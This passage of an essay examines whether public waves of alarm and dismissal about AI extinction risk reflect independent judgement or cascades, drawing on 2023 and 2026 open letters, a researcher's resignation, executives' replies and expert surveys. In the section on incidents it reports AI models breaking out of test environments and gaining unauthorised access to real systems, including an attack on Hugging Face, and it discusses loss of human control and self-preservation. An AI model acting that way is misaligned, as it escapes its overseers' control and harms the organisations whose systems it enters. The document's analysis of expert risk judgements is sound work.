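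In a written exchange, an expert may also never have to defend a bad argument that they would have abandoned after two minutes of questioning. Hemming and colleagues warn that email discussions can take a lot of experts' time and leave disagreements unresolved. By their estimate, an IDEA exercise takes between two weeks and four months to prepare, and collecting the estimates takes another two to six weeks, so the method is too slow for a hospital that has to choose a treatment the same day.

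Experts should discuss the question openly before giving estimates if they do not yet understand it in the same way. If one thinks "prevents migraine" means stopping every attack and another thinks it means halving the number of attacks, averaging their first estimates makes no sense. In the discussion, they can agree on a definition without anyone giving a probability.

Discussion should also come first if the answer depends on combining facts that different people hold. Suppose a chemist knows that a drug breaks down in heat, and a pharmacist knows that the hospital's supply spent a week in a hot warehouse. Neither knows enough alone to judge whether the drug still works, and averaging their separate estimates may hide the problem. Discussion also helps when someone suspects a mistake in a calculation, because they can show it to the others and the group can check it together. The group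 can then use private estimates for whatever remains uncertain.

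## Testing waves of alarm and dismissal about AI

Most people learn what AI researchers think about the dangers of AI from public statements, and researchers can usually read one another's statements before making their own. They disagree most sharply about whether future AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone. Researchers voiced alarm about this in a wave in 2026, while others have publicly dismissed the danger since at least 2016.

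The five tests for an expert majority apply to waves of both alarm and dismissal about AI. They cover the order in which people spoke, the answers they gave before seeing anyone else's, the views they had on record before the wave, the evidence each of them brought, and the effect of a different first speaker. A wave passes a test if the result is evidence against a cascade. If a wave is a cascade, the number of people in it is weaker evidence for their claim, but the claim may still be true.

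### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

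Neither list shows how many people declined to sign. The organisers of the May statement also published only names that met a certain standard, which they thought would give the statement more authority. But the lists show what the signatories were willing to say in 2023, which helps in judging what they said later.

### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter warns of a "real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing development, but it does not call for a slowdown now or mention extinction. The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that its wording is deliberately vague so that people with different views of the danger could sign.

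*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the comments that seventy signers left, copied from the letter's website on the day it appeared. The signature count gives equal weight to Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who did not think the pace of development was dangerous yet, and his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them.

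The *Pacing the Frontier* website lists chief scientists and company founders first, so anyone who signed after July 28 could have been following them. About 93 percent of the 1,224 people who had signed by the next day did so before publication, but they may not have signed independently. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Bloomberg had already reported that the letter was circulating, and early signers may have told their colleagues. The list is not in order of signing, and no public record shows who saw which names, so an observer cannot apply the speaking-order test.

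Some signers did offer evidence of their own. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Dawn Song of Meta described tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Fewer than a dozen of the 70 comments contain first-hand evidence. Most of it concerns how fast AI is improving, which matters to the argument but does not show that people would lose control. Other signers relied on their colleagues' opinions. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for example, referred to "many experts" who thought AI might begin to improve itself explosively within two years.

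At least three signers wanted to make agreement visible. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter would help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google and David Clyde of OpenAI gave similar reasons. Like doctors who prescribe the same drug to make a ward safer, they saw a benefit in agreement itself, so their signatures, though sincere, are not separate estimates of the danger.

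The signatories are also not a representative sample of the industry. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Nobody knows how many of the others disagreed with the letter and how many never saw it. Anthropic's higher share might mean that its staff know more, that the company attracts worried people, or that staff felt safe signing because Amodei had signed.

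The letter therefore fails the test of own evidence for most signers, and the record is too thin to apply the other tests. An observer can treat the letter as about ten first-hand reports, mostly on the speed of progress, and as a dated list of people willing to express concern in July. The total of 1,134 signers adds little information beyond that.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On September 8, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and claimed that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

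Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces many of the replies with timestamps. Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. About three hours later, Wolfe quoted Hubinger and wrote that he did not know how likely extinction was, but that humanity would need luck to avoid a bad outcome.

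Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two safety researchers at Anthropic, also backed Coxon. So did Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. On September 9, a BBC interviewer asked Hinton about Hubinger's estimate, and he called it "not unreasonable". By the next morning, Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would soon and irreversibly lose control of AI (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

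On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development. Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support within about a day.

| Speaker | Earlier public record | What he added in September | Whom he was answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | July letter; lead author of a 2019 paper on AI systems that develop unintended goals | His own estimate; an admission that Anthropic had no plan | Coxon |
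| Marks and Benton | Marks signed the July letter | Support for Coxon's account | Coxon |
| Turner | Safety research at Google DeepMind | A report of what many researchers believe | Coxon |
| Christiano | Safety paper in 2016; estimate of about 22 percent for an AI takeover in 2023 | A judgement that the danger is now near | Coxon |
| Hinton | Warnings since May 2023 | Agreement that 10 percent is reasonable | A question about Hubinger |
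| Amodei | May 2023 statement; two essays earlier in 2026; July letter | Two warning signs and a plan | The industry in general |
| Altman | May 2023 statement; remarks in July | A promise to admit outside evaluators | Amodei |
| Hassabis | May 2023 statement | A link to his company's proposal for a standards body | Amodei |
| Musk | March 2023 letter | No evidence | Amodei |

### What the replies confirm

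Coxon made one claim about AI and another about the people who build it, and most of his supporters were confirming the second. Turner wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, said his view was common among her peers. These people are well placed to know what their colleagues think, so their posts are good evidence that many insiders are afraid, but much weaker evidence that the fear is justified.

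The replies also differed more than the headlines suggested. Coxon wrote about what people thought could happen by 2030, while Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years. Christiano warned of losing control, which doesn't necessarily mean extinction. Even someone who puts the risk slightly above 10 percent thinks humanity will probably survive the decade. If the people who replied had simply copied Coxon, their answers would probably have been more alike.

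### Were the endorsers following Coxon?

Coxon's posts clearly affected when the others spoke, since most of them quoted him or answered questions about him. The posts had much less effect on what the main endorsers believed. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and he put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Hubinger, Marks and Coxon had signed the July letter, but it is milder than their September posts, so it does not prove that they already thought extinction was a serious possibility. Hinton's and Christiano's earlier records are much closer to what they said in September.

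The endorsers therefore pass the test of earlier opinions, though Marks and Benton pass it less clearly than Hinton. For the best-documented speakers, this rules out a cascade that began with Coxon, but not an older one. Christiano and Amodei wrote their 2016 paper together, Hubinger, Marks and Benton work for the same company, and many people in the field have read the same books. Someone would have to trace their arguments back to the 2010s to find out who persuaded whom.

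As a rough estimate, if each of the six endorsers has separate evidence about whether the risk is at least 10 percent, and that evidence is right 60 percent of the time, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 11. The ratio falls to about 5 if the three Anthropic researchers share one source, and to 1.5 if all six views go back to the same early argument. All three figures are too high if people who disagreed with Coxon kept quiet.

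Nobody showed that the endorsers' answers were the same in private, so the test of hidden answers is inconclusive. The speaking-order test is also inconclusive, because Zeteo listed nine people who had sounded the alarm, and a list of people who agree can't show whether or when anyone dissented.

### Would another first speaker have had the same effect?

Others had left AI laboratories with warnings before Coxon, so we can run a crude version of the test with different first speakers. Lichtenberg compares several of these earlier cases. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and accused it of neglecting safety, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about one million. Coxon's thread passed 100 million within days, and paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put it at 169 million by September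 13.

Leike was more senior than Coxon and had made a similar complaint, so the size of the public reaction is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. Chance may have helped Coxon's complaint spread, as it helped some songs in the music experiment. AI systems were also far more capable than in 2024, and Lichtenberg cites polls in which most Americans had turned against new data centres by early 2026. An audience primed by these changes could have reacted strongly to whoever spoke next.

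Among the general public, the wave of alarm fails this test. Most people who shared Coxon's posts had no evidence of their own about AI, and repetition could have made the danger seem more likely, as in an availability cascade. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, but his alarm adds no evidence to what Coxon and Hubinger had said.

This test does not settle the matter for researchers, because nobody knows how many of Leike's or Sharma's colleagues would have endorsed them if journalists had given those colleagues as much attention.

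### Fear in private

Coxon explained the sudden agreement differently. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. If he is right, he was like the retiring official in Kuran's threshold model, who had less to lose by speaking and made it easier for others to speak.

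Some evidence supports this. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes a 2024 letter in which current and former staff complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. In July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, although some may just have wanted to avoid publicity. One anonymous signer at Anthropic wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or four.

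Yet the five anonymous comments on that letter express no more alarm than the signed ones. One, from someone at Meta, suggests that people have exaggerated the security capabilities of leading models. Edwards-Appell used much stronger language under her own name. The sample is too small to show how employees' private views differ from their public ones, and it excludes people who refused to sign even anonymously.

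Coxon himself said that many OpenAI employees had not grasped what was at stake, so he was not describing a fear that everyone in the industry shares. His report of private conversations is first-hand evidence, but only about the people he talked to, and he probably talked most to people who shared his worries.

Still, this explanation fits the main endorsers better than a cascade does. Several had worked on the danger for years and spoke more bluntly after someone else had done so. As in Kuran's model, people can become more candid without having learned anything new.

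### Incidents, selection and interest

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed during the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. This common shock could have alarmed many researchers at once. Amodei cited OpenAI's case, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and Coxon thought that attack had made agreements between companies more likely. Christiano's view that the danger was now near might also reflect recent events.

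The shock cannot explain why Hinton was worried in 2023. It also seems to have only partly motivated the July letter, since just one of the 70 comments mentions the attack on Hugging Face. It may explain the timing of the alarm better than the beliefs behind it, and why people who had warned about AI for years began to ask for a slowdown. An observer should count the incidents as evidence only once, no matter how many researchers reacted to them.

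Selection is harder to dismiss, because most of the endorsers work on AI safety, a field that attracts people who already think AI is dangerous. But they have also studied the question most closely, so an observer can treat their arguments as informed without taking their agreement as representative of AI researchers. A random group of computer vision specialists would be less affected by this selection, but many of them might have no more evidence than an interested outsider.

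Critics also suggest that the companies gain from the alarm. According to Fortune, sceptics see talk of a threat to humanity partly as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leading company may benefit from rules that slow its rivals.

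This is a good reason to discount a chief executive's statement, but it explains little about Coxon, who had given up his job, or Hinton, who had left Google three years earlier. Drake Thomas of Anthropic answered the charge of marketing by saying he would give up his shares for a one percent better chance of survival, though nobody can check that. A company about to sell shares also has reason not to tell investors that its product might kill them.

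### The executives' replies

Amodei had already warned about AI in a January essay, described in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). In June, he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were far slower than the technology. He was therefore not following Coxon when he described the danger, although he said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But his remedy changed between July, when he asked for tools to slow development, and September, when he wanted companies to start slowing down.

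The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he gave two reasons: early signs of AI systems improving themselves, and the attack on Hugging Face. His company has its own data on how much AI contributes to its research, so he could have better evidence than an outsider. But the company controls that data, and outsiders can't count it as more than his word until they have access to it.

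Altman replied that pacing development had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". This is supported by an earlier report, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which says he talked in July about the "need" to slow down. Stephanie Chan of Google likewise noted in her comment on the July letter that Hassabis had already supported having the ability to slow down. Musk, who had asked for a pause in 2023, wrote only "Dario is right".

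These replies pass the test of earlier opinions and mostly fail the test of own evidence. Competition is also an obvious explanation for them, and it does not require learning. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so its leader may wait until a rival offers to slow down as well. Amodei's essay made agreement more attractive, even to someone whose opinion of the danger had not changed. Altman's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees is more informative than a message of support, because OpenAI would have to give something up to keep it.

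Not everyone joined in. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditors but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, questioned Amodei's motives. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Trump and the *Global Times* objected to the policy, and neither objection is evidence about how dangerous AI is.

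### Dismissals from 2016 to 2025

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had argued that it was one. Etzioni's evidence was a survey in which most of the AI specialists who replied thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, if it came at all.

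Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked specialists when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone can think a danger is decades away and still want to prepare for it. The specialists had answered separately, so their answers show no sign of a cascade, but those answers could not support Etzioni's conclusion. His article passes the test of own evidence only on timing.

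The letters of 2023 drew more rejections. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of an AI takeover preposterous. Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research group, argued that AI would help humanity survive other threats. Both had said similar things for years, so neither was following the critics of 2023. In 2015 Ng compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in 2019 LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, which animals acquired through evolution. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected instead that talk of distant catastrophe distracted people from harm AI was already causing.

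Two years later Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. People would therefore have time to adapt and could keep control with familiar methods such as auditing and monitoring. They drew on the history of earlier technologies and had already criticised exaggerated claims about AI in a 2024 book.

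The best-known dismissers therefore do well on the test of earlier opinions and give reasons of their own. Because those reasons differ, one person's mistake is less likely to explain them all. But the differences also make it harder to combine their opinions as evidence for a single conclusion. Ng's comparison with Mars depends on the danger being remote, so it becomes weaker as AI improves. LeCun's argument does not depend on dates, and someone could accept it while thinking that superintelligence is near. Bender's complaint about distraction could be right even if the risk of extinction is high.

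None of this shows how their followers reached the same view. A programmer who dismisses the danger because LeCun does, or fears it because Hinton does, adds no evidence. Those who dismiss the danger have produced no joint letter as large as *Pacing the Frontier*, so there is less of a record of their views to examine.

### Criticism of the alarm in September 2026

A long essay in Prospect, one of the replies to Coxon, described it as odd that a junior researcher had started a panic with claims that Bostrom and others had made for years. The essay also criticised journalists for assuming that the people who make AI must know best. That is a fair criticism of anyone who counted Coxon's job as evidence, but a claim is no weaker for being old.

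Its own case relies partly on other critics, including Bender, who wants more kinds of expertise in the debate, and Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks fears about the future distract regulators from AI's present effects. It also argues that "general intelligence" is a meaningless category and that AI's real successes have come from specialised systems, such as one that predicts protein shapes. The reports from Joseph and other July signers count against this last argument, because they describe general-purpose models doing a large share of skilled research work.

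The essay's argument about distraction is very similar to Bender's earlier objection. The similarity might come from copying, but people who study the social effects of technology could easily reach the same argument independently. Even if they did, it would not be strong evidence about the probability of extinction, because the argument is mainly about which problems deserve attention.

Later that month, three members of a United Nations scientific panel on AI criticised apocalyptic language at an event in New York. Gulf News' *Panel warns apocalyptic AI rhetoric obscures real but uncertain technology risks* reports that Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, answered a reporter's question about Coxon by saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, objected to a debate in which AI either kills everyone or hardly matters.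 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can plausibly extrapolate.

These three criticised the way people talked about the danger, but none of them said it was small in the remarks that Gulf News quotes, so it would be a mistake to count them as dismissers. Bengio signed both letters in 2023, and at the event he called for discussion of how severe the risks might be. The three also spoke at the same event and belong to the same panel, so their agreement is not three separate judgements. Barral's employer has an interest in keeping people calm, and Amodei's may benefit from alarm.

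### Who is missing from the record

Both sides have complained that people who speak out are penalised for it. Coxon thought executives toned down their fears to sound sensible, which would mean they were more alarmed in private than in public. Bender says that news coverage either ignores critics of the industry or puts them in a "sceptics box". If she is right, the coverage makes alarm look more widely shared than it is.

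Stigma could have helped dismissal in particular to spread. Before 2023, a researcher who took extinction seriously might have kept quiet to avoid seeming foolish, and colleagues could then have mistaken that silence for a considered rejection. Hinton left Google before speaking, which is consistent with some pressure of this kind, but he may have done so because of his duties to an employer rather than stigma. The published dismissals do not show what quieter colleagues thought.

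People who are not worried may also stay silent. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has much less reason to write about it than someone who thinks it could kill her children. A count of public statements would then include too many worried people, even if nobody copied anyone or lied. The record of named statements cannot show whether more of the silent people are worried or calm.

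## Comparing public statements on AI risk with separate survey answers

Surveys reach AI researchers who have never signed a letter or posted a warning. Respondents usually cannot see anyone else's answers, so they cannot copy them. But they may already have taken their opinions from the public debate, so matching answers are not always independent judgements.

### Four surveys from before September 2026

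AI Impacts, an organisation that focuses on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster), has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a broader group and asked mostly about attitudes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured how well AI experts knew the arguments about safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study, in which experts saw one another’s anonymous answers between rounds.

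| Survey | Answers collected | People invited | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI preprints | 4,260 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 19,874 authors from six leading conferences and journals | 1,580 |
| Field | Before publication in 2025 | 1,090 people, mostly authors from one conference | 111 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025, in three rounds | A panel of AI and policy experts | 272 |

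AI Impacts and Field both had response rates of about 10 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that figure includes everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3 percent of the people they invited finished it.

### How worried researchers already were

AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In December 2024, the median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Coxon resigned 21 months later, so his posts cannot have caused this concern, but the 2023 letters might have.

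These respondents' question had no deadline and covered a permanent loss of power as well as extinction, so they were not endorsing Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of such a disaster, spread evenly over the next fifty years, would answer 10 percent but put the risk for the next ten years at about 2 percent. Journalists can also misreport deadlines. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Hubinger's ten years to "this decade", which had little more than three years left.

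The median doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but this exaggerates the change. People tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent once half of them say 10 percent or more. That share rose from about 40 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean as 16.2 percent, so the mean rose by only about two points. The two surveys had partly different respondents, which could account for some of that rise.

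O'Donovan and colleagues seem to have found much less concern. When they asked researchers which one thing about AI worried them most, only 3.4 percent named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) or misinformation (8.8 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. AI Impacts also asked how much concern various dangers deserved, and its respondents ranked them similarly. Eighty-three percent said false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers can believe that AI might eventually cause a catastrophe and still worry most about harm they can already see.

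The 3.4 percent figure also leaves out worries about control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately. Adding these brings the total to at most 12 percent, because some answers fell into more than one category and not everyone who mentioned control was thinking of extinction. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and people who expect that may not see AI as a normal technology. But O'Donovan and colleagues did not define the term, so respondents may have had different things in mind.

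### Knowledge of the safety arguments

In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. (Field's abstract puts the share who had heard of the term at 21 percent, but the results table implies that 37 percent knew at least a little about it.)

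The least worried respondents tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may have more reason to read them. The comparison between professions is also fragile, because the average answers published for safety researchers fit a group of only seven people, and most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to. Their shared concern could come from their training as well as from independent study of the evidence.

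### What the Delphi panel adds

Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about 24 risks from AI. For 18 of them, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10 percent if governments and companies took no new precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons, the average was 21.5 percent.

Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so an expert could expect a catastrophe in which nobody died. The mean can also hide how many people are worried, because a few very high answers raise it. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was almost twice the median.

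Saeri and colleagues state that their figures summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies. One heading on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* omits this caution and states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe. Authors in Greenberg's study similarly cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact. Anyone who repeats the heading will pass on the stronger claim.

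The experts did not all choose the same priorities, even after seeing one another's answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that only 26.8 percent put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, though this was the most common choice. Their probabilities could still have moved closer together, so the first-round answers should be used as the separate judgements.

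### Spread-out opinions and a polarised debate

According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the AI Impacts respondents in December 2024 put the risk at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. They were also divided over policy. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent a slower pace.

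If most researchers had copied a few leaders, their estimates should cluster around the leaders' numbers. The wide spread is therefore evidence against a single cascade across the field, but it does not rule out smaller ones, because laboratories or research groups could each have followed their own leaders.

Field argues that AI experts hold two distinct world views. Some see AI as a tool that people can control, and others see it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The evidence is that certain beliefs tend to go together. For example, people who expect AI to remain a tool are also more likely to think they can switch it off. But beliefs can go together even if most people are somewhere in the middle. Respondents rated each statement from 1 to 5. The standard deviation would have been 2 if half had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, and about 1.4 if they had chosen all five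 answers equally often. The actual standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.3, so respondents did not form two extreme camps.

At least 20 percent of respondents must have agreed with both sides, since 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought people generally overstated those risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and co-authors, who classed 41 percent of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent because they saw both high risks and high benefits. Such views are hard to express by signing a one-sentence statement, which may be one reason the public debate looks more polarised than the profession.

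### Are researchers more afraid in private?

Coxon claimed that senior people at AI companies were more frightened than they admitted in public. The surveys are a poor test of this because AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences it sampled from. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worried too much about AI. This is weak evidence against widespread hidden fear in industry, but most firms do not build the most advanced systems.

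Comparing anonymous surveys with public statements does not settle whether people hide their fears, because different people take part in each. Researchers would have to compare the same person's public and private answers. Results also differ between anonymous surveys. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Existential risk from AI survey results*, three earlier surveys had produced much lower estimates than the one under discussion. All four were anonymous, so anonymity does not explain the gap.

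### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They think this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides both their uncertainty and the other risks they might have raised. Journalists can make the problem worse. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the 2023 survey saying that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, although the question had also covered disempowerment.

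AI Impacts' results show how much a question's wording can affect the answers. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the date for a 50 percent chance was 2042. Others estimated when this would be true of every occupation, and the date was 2098. AI Impacts defines the two milestones similarly, so differences in their meaning don't easily explain the 56-year gap. Estimates of the probability of extinction could be just as sensitive to wording.

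Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings, and accepts that the brief description of the 2022 survey may have contributed. AI Impacts also checked its 2023 survey for bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but worried people within each group may still have been more likely to reply. The survey's authors also warn that even experts may estimate an unprecedented risk inaccurately.

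Neither team is neutral. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, while Jack Stilgoe, one of O'Donovan's co-authors, criticises alarm about distant risks. Each team asked a question likely to draw out the kind of concern it already thought important. Readers can use both sets of answers, provided they do not confuse a person's main worry with the probability she assigns to a risk.

### How much non-response could matter

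In January 2024, in the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered how much non-response could have distorted the 2023 survey. If researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more had been three times as likely to reply as the rest, he wrote, their true share would be about 20 percent instead of 40. He called this a significant revision.

The same assumption would reduce the 51 percent in the 2024 survey to 26 percent. If the less worried researchers had been three times as likely to reply, the true share would be 76 percent. Nobody knows which group was more likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. These researchers might worry less because they expect benefits, or more because they expect very powerful systems.

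Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. The median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the median among researchers in 2023. Small changes to the question or two years of progress in AI could explain some of the gap, but people who choose to spend an evening on the subject are probably more worried than most.

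In the AI Impacts survey, about 760 researchers said separately in 2024 that the risk was at least 10 percent. Even if nobody who didn't answer agreed with them, that is nearly 4 percent of those invited.

### Did answers change after the wave?

Between October 1 and 9, 2026, about a month after Coxon resigned, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had contributed to AI papers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 percent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

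In December 2024, only 34 percent of the AI Impacts respondents preferred a slower pace. With 103 people, chance could shift a result by about ten points in either direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But AI Impacts asked which global pace would make people most optimistic, whereas Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems and let people choose to stop. The two groups may also have differed from the start, so the comparison cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. Even a real change could have come from the attack on Hugging Face or from progress in AI since 2024.

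The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters, which may allow a better comparison. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a round held in April and May 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that in late spring the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of the world's population. If the institute asks the same people the same question again, it can measure how much each person's answer has changed since before the wave. It would still need to separate the effect of other people's opinions from the effect of the summer's incidents.

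### A study that would settle more

Researchers could make that separation with a panel that starts before the next wave of public statements. They might recruit 3,000 people at random from a list of authors at the main AI conferences and a list of technical staff at the leading AI companies. Paying participants for each completed questionnaire would make it less likely that only people with strong opinions took part.

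Every three months, members would privately estimate the probability of extinction by a fixed date and, separately, the probability of a permanent loss of human control. They would give their main reasons and list any evidence they had examined themselves. They would also say whether they would sign a public warning under their own name.

When a wave came, everyone would answer the same questions again before seeing any colleague's reply. The organisers would then show a random half of the panel ten real, anonymous estimates from other members, without reasons. A week later, both halves would answer once more. Both would have been exposed to the same news, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from seeing those estimates.

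Each person would see a different random sample of ten estimates, so some would see more alarming numbers than others. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of each sample would typically be about six points above or below the panel's average. The organisers could then measure how closely people followed the numbers they saw, without deceiving anyone.

If 1,800 members stayed to the end and the changes in their estimates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference between the halves. A panel of 103 could reliably detect only a difference of about eight points or more. The organisers would also need to check whether the people who dropped out had been more or less worried than those who stayed.

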